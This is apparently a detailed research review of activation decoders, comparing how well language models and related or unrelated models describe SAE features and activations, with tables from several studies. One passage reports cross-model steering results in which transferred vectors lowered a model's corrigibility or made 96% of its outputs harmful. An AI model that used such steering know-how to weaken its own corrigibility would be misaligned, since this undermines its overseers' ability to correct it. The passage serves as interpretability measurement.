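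Results on adapters from Pepper and colleagues fit this explanation. When they trained an unrestricted affine map on Llama Scope features, its loss fell to 0.64 on the training set but only to 1.74 on unseen features, which they describe as learning a lookup table. The αh + b map reached 1.79 on unseen features, with almost no gap between the two sets. They also took maps trained on SAE features and tested them on a different kind of vector, the Wikipedia topics. The αh + b map identified 8.7% of the topics, while a more flexible map that had done better on unseen features identified 0.8%. A decoder that has to learn the conversion from SAE features alone may also score well on other SAE features but poorly on other kinds of vectors. Qwen's case differs because the researchers trained the whole model and not just a map.

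This study did not train Qwen on full activations, so the 42% measures how well its skill carried over from features to activations. Qwen might do much better if trained on full activations. An activation oracle gets that kind of training, because its context-prediction task uses full activations from ordinary text.

A lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain the low scores. Many features have simple descriptions such as "city names", and a 70-billion-parameter model from the same developer surely knows nearly everything about such concepts that the 8B model does. Yet it came last among the trained decoders on all three tests. Its extra knowledge could not help if the vector was not in a form it could use.

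On differences, the trained subject scored 32.0 and the same-layer nearest neighbour scored 28.6, so the subject's result is less impressive than the comparison with Qwen suggests. The nearest neighbour also beat untrained SelfIE by more than seven points. On these vectors, a trained decoder improves only a little on a good dictionary of labelled features.

### How much training data each decoder needs

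Li, Guo and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B, the subject, and Qwen3-8B on smaller sets of features. With 1,024 features per layer (about 32,000 in total, or 0.8% of the full training set), the subject reached 71% of its final judge score, or about 54 points. Qwen reached 35% of its own, lower final score, or about 25 points. At this stage Qwen was worse than the untrained subject, which scores 40 with SelfIE, and it needed thousands of features per layer to catch up.

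With 0.8% of the data, the subject scored 77% of what Qwen did with all the data, and 93% of what the all-layer nearest neighbour did. Li, Guo and colleagues say that the subject needs over a hundred times fewer labelled features than the nearest neighbour. But in their own example, the subject trained on about 1,000 features per layer matched a nearest neighbour search among 32,000, a factor of about 30. The larger figure fits a comparison with the complete dictionary, where the nearest neighbour still scored slightly higher.

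On unseen features, more data closed most of the gap between the two models. Qwen scored less than half as high as the subject with 1,024 features per layer and 92% as high with the full set. On full activations, the same amount of data did not close the gap, and the subject was ahead at every stage, according to the scaling curves.

In her essay *Introspective Interpretability*, Belinda Li, the study's first author, offers a reason for the head start. A model that explains itself can use its existing coordinates and mechanisms for understanding language, while an outside model must first learn to convert between coordinates and approximate the subject's mechanisms. The study similarly suggests that the small training set may only teach the subject to connect existing activation patterns with the words for them. This fits the scaling curves well, but it applies equally to a sibling that shares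 the subject's coordinates, such as Llama-3-8B. Li, Guo and colleagues did not report curves for that model, so it is unclear whether the subject learns any faster than it does.

The essay also defines privileged access more narrowly than the study does. A model has privileged access if it explains itself more accurately than another model can, given the same resources for training and inference and access to the subject's inputs and outputs. An advantage that disappears with more data would still count, because the comparison holds the amount of data fixed, but a tie with a sibling would not. The condition about inputs is also stricter than the experiment, in which the decoders received only a direction and a layer number. An outside model that could run the subject on text and look for what activates a feature would have another way to explain that feature.

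### In Gemma, the sibling beats the subject

Li, Guo and colleagues repeated the test on unseen features with Gemma-2-9B as the subject. Gemma scored 43.5 on its own features, and Llama-3.1-8B, now the outside decoder, scored 34.5 on them. The two nearest-neighbour methods scored 32.4 and 33.1, so a fully trained outside decoder was barely better than copying a label. Untrained SelfIE scored 24.1.

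The best decoder was Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, with 57.1. It led the subject by almost 14 points, while the subject led Llama by 9. Li, Guo and colleagues think chat training gave the Instruct model abilities that outweighed any small change in its coordinates. That is plausible, since describing a feature in answer to a question is close to what chat models learn to do. Oddly, though, the same kind of training made no clear difference with Llama. Gemma's chat training may have been more useful for this task, or the base model may have learnt the format less well. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

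The result also weakens the comparison between Gemma and Llama. If chat training can raise scores by up to 14 points, an outside chat model might have beaten the Gemma base model on Gemma's own features. The researchers tested only the base version of Llama as the outside model. They also scored only unseen features, where Qwen had come closest to the original subject, so it's unclear from the replication whether the drop on full activations is specific to Llama.

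He, Zhao and colleagues (*SAEExplainer*, 2026) start their decoders from chat-trained versions of their three subject models, Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-8B. They expect the vectors to be compatible because the chat-trained versions have the same width as the subjects, but shared ancestry is a more likely reason.

### A larger relative with a better map

The 70B decoder is a poor test of whether size helps, because its map was randomly initialized. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer test in *SAEVerbalizer*, using Google's Gemma 3 models. They trained the 1B and 4B models to describe their own SAE features, using 24,000 labelled features each. For comparison, they trained the 27B model on 48,000 of its own features, then gave it features from the two smaller models without training the decoder further.

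An affine map, fitted by matching the two models' activations on unlabelled web text, carried the features across. The models share a tokenizer, as the Vicuna and Pythia pairs did, and the layers were about a quarter of the way through each model. A feature is a direction to be added to an activation, so only the matrix W from the map Wx + b applies to it, because the constant cancels:

(W(h + v) + b) − (Wh + b) = Wv

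The scores are the percentage of descriptions that a language-model judge considered to agree with Neuronpedia's, on three sets of features.

| Subject and test set | Subject decodes itself (%) | 27B decodes through the map (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1B, 1,000 features, ordinary filter | 17.6 | 18.2 |
| 1B, 1,000 features, strict filter | 14.7 | 17.4 |
| 1B, 200 low-numbered features, strict filter | 35.5 | 39.0 |
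| 4B, 1,000 features, ordinary filter | 37.6 | 32.8 |
| 4B, 1,000 features, strict filter | 39.4 | 32.1 |
| 4B, 200 low-numbered features, strict filter | 56.0 | 49.0 |

The gains for the 1B model are small enough to be noise, especially since each result comes from a single training run. Meng and colleagues also used the set of 200 features to decide when to stop training the map, which favours the 27B model on that set. The losses for the 4B model are more convincing. The 4B model described its own features better than the 27B model did, despite being about a seventh of the size and trained on half as many examples.

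This is some support for the subject's advantage, but for a weaker one than the 70B result suggests. The 27B decoder reached 81% to 88% of the 4B model's accuracy without being given any labelled features from that model. With a few thousand, it might have caught up. It is also hard to know how much the map lost in the conversion. The 27B model scored 52.3% on its own features under the ordinary filter and 32.8% on the 4B model's, but features from different SAEs may not be equally easy to describe.

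The 1B result suggests that a decoder's greater general ability can offset the subject's advantage in describing its own features. When the subject is a weak decoder, a stronger related model can describe those features at least as well as the subject does.

### Many of the reference descriptions are wrong

The judge's scores depend on Neuronpedia's labels, many of which are poor. Li, Guo and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that the judge had scored 0. They attributed 43.5% to bad labels, 11% to mistakes by the judge and 18% to features that are active too rarely to describe easily. Only 27% were plain errors by the decoder. In one case, a feature was active on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". Neuronpedia's label was about computational and algorithmic processes, while the decoder described the feature as "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts".

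The judge is also less reliable than its reported 81.25% agreement with humans implies, because that figure includes partial credit for near misses. One person compared 100 pairs of predicted descriptions and said which was better in each pair, or that they were equal. The judge's ratings matched that person's answer in 64 cases and gave the opposite preference in only three, so averages over many features should still be informative.

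Other groups have found similar problems with the labels. Meng and colleagues inspected 200 random features of Gemma 3 27B and found no coherent pattern in what activated 155 of them. The labels were accurate for 23 of the other 45, so only 11.5% of the sample had both a clear pattern and a correct label. For this reason, they filtered the labels before using them. A study by He and colleagues examined features of Llama-3.1-8B from a smaller set of Llama Scope SAEs. At one layer, texts generated from the default labels activated the corresponding feature 34% of the time, compared with 56% for labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 58% for descriptions from their own trained decoder.

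In Li, Guo and colleagues' study, the decoder also outperformed the labels it learnt from. The subject's descriptions of unseen features had a simulator score of 45.1, compared with 43.3 for the labels. This is probably because the labels' errors are fairly random, so a decoder trained on many labels learns the regular relation between directions and meanings but cannot predict the individual mistakes.

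Bad labels should make the decoders look more alike, because an accurate description of a mislabelled feature loses points whichever model wrote it. This could have hidden a larger gap between Qwen and the subject. But the simulator score does not compare answers with the labels, and it gives almost the same ratio on unseen features, with Qwen scoring 40.6 and the subject 45.1 (90%). So noisy labels are probably not the main reason Qwen looks so good on features and so bad on full activations.

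### The outside decoders had different training

Li, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of the 8B decoders, but could only use LoRA for the 70B model. The subject scored slightly higher with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, reaching 50.6 on full activations and 34.0 on differences. But LoRA may still have handicapped the 70B model, which, unlike the subject, needed a map from the subject's activations to its own.

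LoRA applied to that map as well, so training could add only a small correction to each layer's random starting map. Most of the map would stay random, and the decoder would have to learn to use scrambled vectors. The 70B model's low scores therefore can't show that a larger relative is a worse decoder than the subject, though the study uses them to argue that matching the subject matters more than a ninefold increase in size.

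It is less clear whether Qwen received its vectors through a random map. The study lists it among the models that needed a randomly initialised map because their width differed from the subject's, but the appendix gives Qwen and the subject the same width, 4,096. If Qwen did use a random map, some of its disadvantage comes from that choice. But full fine-tuning could change the whole map, which may partly explain why Qwen did better than the 70B model on features.

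The number of model pairs is also small, with only one decoder from an unrelated family for each of the two subjects. Qwen and Llama differ in training data, languages and depth as well as in the orientation of their activations, so we can't tell from one pair which difference matters. Across the decoders, accuracy broadly followed how similar their activations were to the subject's. Models also had some advantage in explaining themselves on two further tasks, predicting the effects of replaced activations and of removed hints. The most useful missing comparison is an unrelated chat model of the subject's size, with a map fitted to full activations before training. It would show how much of Qwen's drop from 70.3 on features to 21.1 on activations comes from being a different model and how much from never having learnt to convert ordinary activations.

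## Does accuracy follow the similarity of the two models' activations?

Li, Guo and colleagues argue that some of their decoders describe the subject's activations better than others because their own activations resemble the subject's more closely. Their ranking fits this explanation, and so does an experiment in which they improved the map between two models. But they measured similarity by whether two models use the same coordinates, and models with different coordinates may still represent the same things in almost the same way.

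### What it means to share a representation space

In the strictest sense, two models share a space if they use the same coordinates. A vector then has the same meaning in both, so researchers can copy it from one to the other unchanged.

More loosely, two models share a space if a linear or affine map turns one model's activations into the other's. Their raw numbers may then look completely unrelated. Suppose a model uses two numbers for each text, the first for how positive it is and the second for how formal. A very positive, slightly formal text gets the activation (3, 1). Another model holds the same information but rotated by a quarter turn, which sends every (x, y) to (−y, x), so its activation for this text is (−1, 3). The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

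(3 × (−1) + 1 × 3) / (√10 × √10) = 0

The result is 0 for every other text too, because x × (−y) + y × x always cancels. A decoder built for the first model would decode (−1, 3) as slightly negative and very formal, and both are wrong. But the map that sends (x, y) to (y, −x) turns (−1, 3) back into exactly (3, 1).

In the loosest sense of similarity, two models hold the same information but no linear map converts between them. For example, one model might store whether a speaker is pleased and whether the speaker is sincere, each as +1 or −1. Another might store whether the speaker is pleased and whether those two values match, also as +1 or −1. Multiplying the second model's two numbers gives the speaker's sincerity. But a linear map can only rescale and add them, and if all four combinations are equally common, its best estimate of sincerity is 0 for every speaker. Decoding across such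 a pair would need a nonlinear adapter, or enough fine-tuning for the decoder to learn the conversion.

### Two measures that assume the same coordinates

Li, Guo and colleagues used two measures of similarity, and the simpler is dot-product similarity. They ran the decoder and the subject on the same text, took the dot product of their activations at the same layer and token position, and averaged over texts, layers and positions. They report it as a percentage, so they presumably scaled the vectors to length 1 first, which would make it cosine similarity.

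The other measure, feature-pattern similarity, uses one of the subject's SAE features and the texts on which it is most active. Each token gives two dot products, one between the feature's direction and the subject's activation, and one between the same direction and the decoder's activation. The score is the correlation between these two series across tokens. For example, if the dot products for a "city names" feature peak on "Tokyo" and "Paris" in both models, the correlation is high.

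| Decoder | Feature-pattern similarity (%) | Dot-product similarity (%) | Score on full activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 93.7 | 96.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 88.6 | 85.3 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, after a fitted map | 54.3 | 21.5 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 21.1 |

Ranking the decoders by either measure gives the same order as ranking them by their scores on full activations. The order is nearly the same for unseen SAE features, where Instruct scores a tenth of a point higher than Llama-3-8B. Li, Guo and colleagues mention a few outliers, such as the 70B model, which does well on unseen features by the simulator score.

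Four decoders are too few to establish much. There are 24 ways to rank them, so an unrelated quantity would match the order of accuracy by chance one time in 24. The two small Llama models are nearly tied, and counting them as one raises the chance to one in six. The decoders most similar to the subject also share the most training data with it, so shared knowledge could also explain the ranking.

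A test within a single decoder would be more informative, because it could compare results across the test set's 1,550 features while keeping the decoder's general knowledge constant. Feature-pattern similarity varies a lot between features, with a standard deviation of about 15 points for Llama-3-8B. Researchers could check whether Llama-3-8B's descriptions are better for the features on which it is most similar to the subject.

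### Why Qwen's score of 0.1% tells us little

The 0.1% for Qwen shows that it doesn't use the subject's coordinates, as expected of a separately trained model. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±1/√4096, or ±1.6%, which averages to near zero over many texts. Qwen's activations could be an exact rotation of Llama's and still give this result.

The bottom two rows of the table aren't really comparable. Li, Guo and colleagues measured the 70B model's similarity to the subject after fitting a map to align their activations, but they compared Qwen's activations with the subject's directly. Qwen might have scored higher than the 70B model if they had fitted a map for it too.

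Both measures also match activations by layer number and token position. Qwen has 36 layers and the subject has 32. Their tokenizers also differ, so the same token position can correspond to different words. These mismatches would lower the measured similarity even if the two models had identical coordinates.

The study's main text mentions a mismatch in width between Qwen and the subject, but its appendix gives them the same width. The raw similarity figure supports the appendix, because a dot product requires vectors of equal width. Qwen may therefore not have needed a map. The released code should show whether the researchers used one anyway. If they did, the raw similarity does not describe the vectors that Qwen received.

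Some measures of similarity, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), are not affected by rotation. CKA measures how closely the similarities between texts inside one model match those inside the other. It would give a perfect score in the two-number example. CKA values for these decoders would help to distinguish Qwen's unfamiliar coordinates from any deeper difference in what it represents.

### A better map for the 70B model

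The nearest thing to a causal test is the pair of maps that Li, Guo and colleagues tried with Llama-3.1-70B. One map started from random numbers. They fitted the other in advance on web text, by minimising the distance between the 70B model's activation and the converted activation of the subject:

‖h_decoder − Π_ℓ h_subject‖

They then trained the decoder on the same labelled features in both cases. The decoder's size, knowledge and original training were therefore the same.

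| Test | Random map | Fitted map | Subject as decoder | Share of the gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen features, judge | 63.9 | 74.1 | 76.2 | 83 |
| Full activations, simulator | 12.6 | 33.8 | 49.7 | 57 |
| Differences, simulator | 12.2 | 20.6 | 32.0 | 42 |

Better alignment nearly tripled one model's score on full activations without adding to its knowledge. This is much stronger evidence that the representation space matters than the ranking of four decoders is.

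The size of the effect is harder to interpret. LoRA left the random map mostly random, so the difference might have been smaller if the researchers had trained that map freely. The fitted map had also learnt from ordinary activations on text from FineWeb, the same web collection used in the test of full activations, while the random map learnt only from SAE features. So the experiment changed the decoder's exposure to full activations as well as its alignment with the subject.

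Even with the fitted map, the 70B model was still much less accurate than the subject on full activations and differences. The most obvious explanation is that the map fit poorly, since a dot-product similarity of 21.5% is low after training a map to match two sets of vectors. If this figure is a cosine, less than 5% of a typical converted vector's squared length lies in the direction of its target (0.215² ≈ 0.046).

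The choice of layers may have contributed to this. Li, Guo and colleagues describe matching activations from the same layer number in both models. Layer 30 is near the end of the 32-layer subject model but less than 40% of the way through the 80-layer 70B model. Ghandeharioun and colleagues had found that maps between the Vicuna models and between the Pythia models worked better for layers at corresponding depths. Fitting the map between such layers might close more of the gap.

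Some of the gap could also remain even with the best possible linear map if the two models represent some things in ways that no linear map can convert. The experiment can't distinguish this from a badly fitted map, so we need studies that test the maps themselves.

### Moving concepts between unrelated models

*Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested linear maps that move steering vectors between the chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B. A steering vector is a direction that pushes a model's output towards a concept when added to the model's activations. One way to make a vector for happiness is to average the difference between a model's activations on happy and sad versions of the same texts. The study covered eleven concepts, including fear, fairness and corrigibility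 (a model's willingness to accept correction).

The corrigibility results for Llama-2 show why the map matters. Without steering, it gave the corrigible answer a probability of 63.8%, and with its own steering vector 91.2%. Here is what happened with vectors from the other models:

| Source of the vector | Map | Probability of the corrigible answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | Fitted | 91.4 |
| Llama-3.1 | Fitted | 91.4 |
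| Llama-3.1 | None | 56.0 |
| Llama-3.1 | Random | 50.2 |
| Qwen2 | Random | 47.2 |

Llama-2 and Llama-3.1 have the same width and developer, but they evidently don't share coordinates. Without a map, a corrigibility vector from Llama-3.1 made Llama-2 less corrigible than no steering did. With a fitted map, a vector from another company's model worked as well as Llama-2's own.

Huang and colleagues count only 4 failures in 216 cases. Their printed results contain 108 comparisons. The moved vector did worse than no steering in 10 of them, but so did the receiving model's own vector each time, so the map was probably not the cause.

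These results look like strong evidence that the models share a space up to a linear map. However, Huang and colleagues fitted each map on the same texts that defined the concept, and this makes success almost automatic. Write h⁺ and h⁻ for the source model's activations on the two versions of a text, and T for the map. If T converts every activation correctly, then

average(h⁺ − h⁻) T = average(h⁺T − h⁻T)

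and the right-hand side is simply the receiving model's own steering vector. With fewer texts than the source vector has dimensions (4,096 for the Llama models), a least-squares fit can usually convert every one of them exactly, even if the two models have nothing in common. Success then shows only that the receiving model responds to its own steering vector.

Using a map fitted on texts about one concept to move the vector for another is a better test. This often works, though less reliably than using a map fitted on the concept's own texts. Moved vectors did worse than no steering in 22 of the 108 printed comparisons (Huang and colleagues count 17 in 216). Some of the other effects were much smaller. Llama-3.1's harmfulness vector made 96% of Llama-2's outputs harmful when the map was fitted on texts about harmfulness, but 36% when it was fitted on unrelated texts. For Qwen2's vector, the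 figure fell only from 96% to 94%. Many of the texts had the same two-choice format, which may have helped the maps work across concepts.

*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings (2025)* avoids the problem by fitting a linear map between the unembedding vectors of two models, then using that map to move steering vectors from one model to the other. A model has one unembedding vector for each token, which it uses to score that token as the next word. The method worked from the 1B and 3B Llama 3 models to the 8B version, and between sizes of GPT-2. Because these models are related, the result is weaker evidence about models from separate families.

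Steering is also easier than decoding. A steering vector is an average over many texts, so errors in converting individual activations tend to cancel out. It only has to move the output in one broad direction, whereas a decoder may need to recover one name from one activation.

### What the receiving model can do with a converted activation

Model stitching tests how well a map converts whole activations from one model to another. Researchers run one model up to a middle layer, convert its activations with the map, and let the other model finish the computation. Chen, Merullo and colleagues stitched pairs of models from the same family, fitting affine maps in both directions at once, and measured the next-token prediction loss (lower is better).

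| Smaller → larger model | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller, finished by larger | Larger, finished by smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M → 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small → medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2 2B → 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The stitched GPT-2 model, with its smaller half first, predicted text about as well as GPT-2 small, so the larger model's layers could evidently use what the smaller one had computed. The stitched Gemma model was much worse than the small model alone. Its loss was 3.28, which corresponds to choosing among about 27 equally likely tokens, while the small model's loss was 2.52, which corresponds to about 12. The 9B model's layers predict text better than the 2B model's, but not when they start from a converted 2B activation.

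Converting activations from one model's space to another's need not lose much information. Chen, Merullo and colleagues converted the 2B model's activations into the 9B model's space and back, then let the 2B model finish its computation, and its loss rose by less than 1%. The small increase is not very surprising, because the larger space has room for an exact copy of the smaller one and they trained the two maps to undo each other. But it shows that a vector can contain nearly everything the source model needs while being in a poor form for the receiver.

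How well a map works also depends on the content it transfers. Chen, Merullo and colleagues took steering vectors that made Gemma answer in a particular European language and moved them between models. For some languages the moved vector worked about as well as the receiving model's own, and for others it had almost no effect. A single similarity score for a pair of models would not show this variation.

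Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, found a larger gap between how similar the activations were and how useful they were. They fitted a linear map from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, two models that share a tokenizer and an architecture. The converted activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the larger model's own. They then gave both models multi-step questions and replaced the larger model's activations two thirds of the way through with converted ones from the smaller model.

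| What the larger model received | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| No replacement | 8.8 |
| Its own activations, reinserted | 8.8 |
| Converted activations | 0.3 |
| Converted activations, rescaled to the right length | 0.8 |
| Converted activations from the wrong question, in matched prompts | 0.5 |
| Random vectors of the right length | 0.0 |

Reinserting the model's own activations did no harm, so the procedure itself did not cause the failure. The converted vectors were too short, but this explains little of the failure, because correcting their length barely helped. Zhang and Xin had fitted the map to vectors of length 1, and the converted vectors had a length of about 0.85, compared with 69 for the larger model's own vectors.

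Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.97 still differ by about 23% of their length, and here the error affected every token of the prompt. The map also left about 12% of the variation between activations unexplained. The information that distinguishes one answer from another may be a small part of the total variation. If so, a map can score well and still lose that information.

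Zhang and Xin limit their conclusion to one pair of small models, one task and one layer. The larger model answered fewer than one question in eleven correctly even with its own state intact, so it had little ability to preserve. Replacing a model's entire state is also much more disruptive than inserting a few vectors into an otherwise normal prompt, as is done with a decoder. The maps from Vicuna 7B to Vicuna 13B worked under those easier conditions without training the decoder.

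The result is still a reason to measure accuracy directly rather than infer it from similarity. Fitting a map by distance gives equal weight to all errors of the same size, whether or not the receiving model is sensitive to them. Zhang and Xin suggest training the map for what the receiver can use instead. In activation decoding, that means training the map to reduce errors in the decoder's answers, so that it learns to preserve the parts of the activation that affect those answers.

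## Can a decoder from an unrelated model family match the subject's own?

Two studies give almost opposite answers. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained Ministral to decode Llama's activations, and it averaged 8% on six fact tasks, compared with 64% for Llama decoding its own. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, Zhao, He and colleagues trained Qwen models that decoded Llama's activations about as well as Llama did. The results most likely conflict because the Qwen decoders had much broader training and were tested only on the kinds of question they had trained on, though the studies also differ in their adapters, training questions and scoring.

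### Ministral as a decoder for Llama

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained Ministral-8B-Instruct with LIT to decode activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the same settings as for Llama's own decoder. The training questions, from Pan and colleagues, were about how an assistant would behave under a given instruction. Without an adapter, Ministral had to learn both the task and the conversion between the two models' coordinates during fine-tuning.

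The test questions asked for facts, such as a country's currency, and the researchers scored each response by whether it matched the expected answer. They also ran Patchscopes between the two models, using an affine map but not training the decoder.

| Task | LIT, Llama (layers 1–15) | LIT, Llama (layer 15) | LIT, Ministral | Patchscopes, Llama | Patchscopes, Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
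| Country and currency | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Food and country | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Product and company | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Star and constellation | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The first column shows the Llama scores from the study's own comparison of the two decoders. The study labels them as layer 15, but they are identical to the averages over layers 1 to 15 that it gives elsewhere. The second column shows the true layer-15 scores, from another of the study's tables. The mislabelling makes little difference to the average.

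We can learn little about model families from the Patchscopes scores, because Llama's own score was already so low. The scores are also noisy. A second set of scores for Llama under the same conditions averages about 0.10 instead of 0.12. In a broader test, running the same Patchscopes code in a different order changed the average from 0.38 to 0.49.

The drop with LIT is far too large to be noise. Ministral couldn't use Llama's vectors for these questions, although it could answer most of them and learn the method. It averaged 0.68 when it read the text and 0.63 on its own layer-15 activations.

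Ministral could use the activations to some extent for questions like those it had trained on. In one example, the hidden instruction made the assistant talk in metaphors about art and design. Ministral came close, answering that the assistant would be creative and artistic and would focus on the beauty of patterns. On the fact questions, its answers were fluent but wrong. Given the activations for a sentence about paella, it said the dish came from Japan. Given those for a sentence about a battalion in Vietnam, it described a new species of butterfly from Australia. The researchers picked these two examples because they were failures, but they add that most outputs were far from correct.

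Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues don't conclude that decoding across families is impossible, and they suggest that their training may have been inadequate.

### How Universal Activation Verbalizer works

Universal Activation Verbalizer (UAV) places a trained adapter between the subject and the decoder. The idea comes from image-description models, where an adapter turns the output of a separate vision network into vectors that a language model can process like words. *Rep2Text* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, uses the same approach. Its adapter turns one activation into a sequence of token embeddings, and a decoder reconstructs the original text from them. The decoder can be a copy of the subject or a different model.

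In the main UAV experiment, the subject is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the decoder is Qwen3-4B. Llama processes a text of up to 64 tokens, and the researchers save the last token's activation at layer 27 of 32. This activation contains 4,096 numbers, while Qwen3-4B's vectors contain 2,560.

The adapter first expands the activation into eight vectors of Qwen's width. Each of 64 trained "queries" then takes a weighted mixture of those eight vectors through two layers of attention. The resulting 64 soft tokens are vectors that replace word embeddings in Qwen's prompt but need not correspond to actual words. The adapter has about 241 million parameters, compared with about 10.5 million for an affine map between the same two widths.

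Training has two stages. In the first, Qwen stays frozen and only the adapter learns. Qwen receives the soft tokens and a fixed question about what they encode, and it has to write out the original text. For a text with tokens t_1 to t_n and soft tokens z, training minimises

loss = −(1/n) Σ log p(t_j | z, t_1, …, t_(j−1))

Here p is the probability that Qwen assigns to each correct token, given the soft tokens and the correct tokens before it. The collection contains about 469,000 texts, including encyclopaedia entries, news, scientific abstracts, tweets and chatbot requests. The researchers used about 357,000 of them for training and set the rest aside.

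The second stage trains the adapter and a LoRA on the decoder together, using about 950,000 questions and answers. For example, Llama might process a sentence describing Bacqueville as a commune in northern France. Qwen receives only the soft tokens and the question "What country is this place located in?", and should answer "France". The questions don't name their subject, so the decoder can't answer by recognising a name.

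To reduce the training needed for each new subject, Zhao and colleagues also tried keeping the decoder and its LoRA from an earlier subject and training only a new adapter. If this works, the LoRA must have learnt something more general than how to handle one model's vectors.

### A small gap on Llama's activations

The test has 1,500 questions, 100 from each of the 15 sources used in the second stage. Of these, 700 ask for facts, 593 ask about things like topic or tone, and 207 ask for the gist of a text. Zhao and colleagues also ran the older methods with Llama as its own decoder.

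| Method | Decoder | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | ROUGE-L, facts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAV | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.286 | 0.379 | 0.295 |
| UAV | Qwen3-4B | 0.274 | 0.369 | 0.265 |
| UAV, new adapter with reused LoRA | Qwen3-4B | 0.257 | 0.346 | 0.240 |
| LatentQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.285 | 0.370 | 0.280 |
| Activation oracle | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.273 | 0.362 | 0.263 |
| SelfIE | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.066 | −0.136 | 0.022 |
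| Patchscopes | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.071 | −0.147 | 0.017 |

With UAV, Llama beat Qwen3-4B by 0.012 on ROUGE-L and 0.010 on BERTScore. To see how much these differences depended on the choice of questions, the researchers repeatedly resampled the 1,500 questions and recalculated them. The 95% interval was 0.002 to 0.022 for ROUGE-L, and the BERTScore interval just reached zero. Llama's answer had the higher ROUGE-L score on 53.5% of questions. The subject therefore probably has a small but real advantage here, though its decoder is also twice the size of Qwen's.

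The whole gap in ROUGE-L comes from questions about facts. Qwen was slightly ahead on the other two kinds. Zhao and colleagues think facts are more sensitive to errors in the conversion, because a small error can change one name into another without changing the topic.

Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B showed no clear difference in how well they decoded Gemma-3-4B's activations. Gemma was 0.004 ahead on ROUGE-L and 0.004 behind on BERTScore, and the intervals for both differences include zero. This comparison is fairer than the one with Llama because the two decoders are about the same size. When Gemma-3-12B was the subject, its own decoder generally did better, especially on facts.

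In UAV, even the subject decodes its own activations through a newly trained adapter, which feeds them into its embedding layer. This could remove any advantage the subject has from already using the same coordinates. LatentQA inserts the vectors directly into a copy of Llama, without conversion, yet it scored about the same as UAV with Llama. With this much training data, direct access to the subject's coordinates does not seem to help much.

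The choice of training method can matter more than the choice of decoder. When Qwen3-4B decoded its own activations, UAV scored 0.254 on ROUGE-L, LatentQA 0.235 and the activation oracle 0.198. The gap between UAV and the oracle is more than four times the gap between Llama and Qwen3-4B as decoders for Llama. If one team's outside decoder scores differently from another team's same-model decoder, the difference could therefore easily come from their training methods.

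### Reusing the decoder for other subjects

Reusing the LoRA lowered accuracy somewhat on Llama's activations, where ROUGE-L fell from 0.274 to 0.257. In the opposite direction, Qwen3-4B scored 0.260 on its own activations with a LoRA trained on Llama's, compared with 0.254 after full training on its own. The full training used somewhat different settings, so the small gain may not mean anything. But the LoRA evidently learnt mostly how to answer the questions, and the adapter did most of the conversion.

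Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B fully on three other subjects:

| Subject | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.274 | 0.369 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.266 | 0.354 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.269 | 0.355 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.299 | 0.377 |

Qwen3-4B scored highest when decoding Yi, the largest of the four subjects and more than eight times the decoder's size. This is promising for auditing large models with small decoders, but the study has no result for Yi decoding itself, so Yi's activations may just be easier to decode.

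An outside decoder can also take less compute to train. For Gemma-3-12B, using Qwen3-4B instead of Gemma itself cut the first training stage from 7.1 to 2.7 GPU-hours per pass through the data, and the second from 26.5 to 11.6. The validation loss rose by 0.059, which would normally mean about 6% more uncertainty per token, but Gemma and Qwen split text into tokens differently, so their losses are not strictly comparable. Zhao and colleagues attribute the reduction in compute to storing the activations in advance, so that the subject doesn't have to stay in memory. But a same-model decoder can use stored activations too, so much of the reduction probably comes from training a decoder a third of the size.

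### Larger decoders from another family

Zhao and colleagues then kept Llama's layer-27 activations and tried four sizes of Qwen3.

| Decoder | Validation loss | Word overlap (F1) | ROUGE-L | chrF | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.917 | 0.250 | 0.239 | 0.248 | 0.323 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.639 | 0.284 | 0.274 | 0.281 | 0.369 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.563 | 0.294 | 0.283 | 0.291 | 0.368 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.505 | 0.309 | 0.296 | 0.300 | 0.388 |
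| Llama-3.1-8B (the subject) | – | 0.297 | 0.286 | 0.290 | 0.379 |

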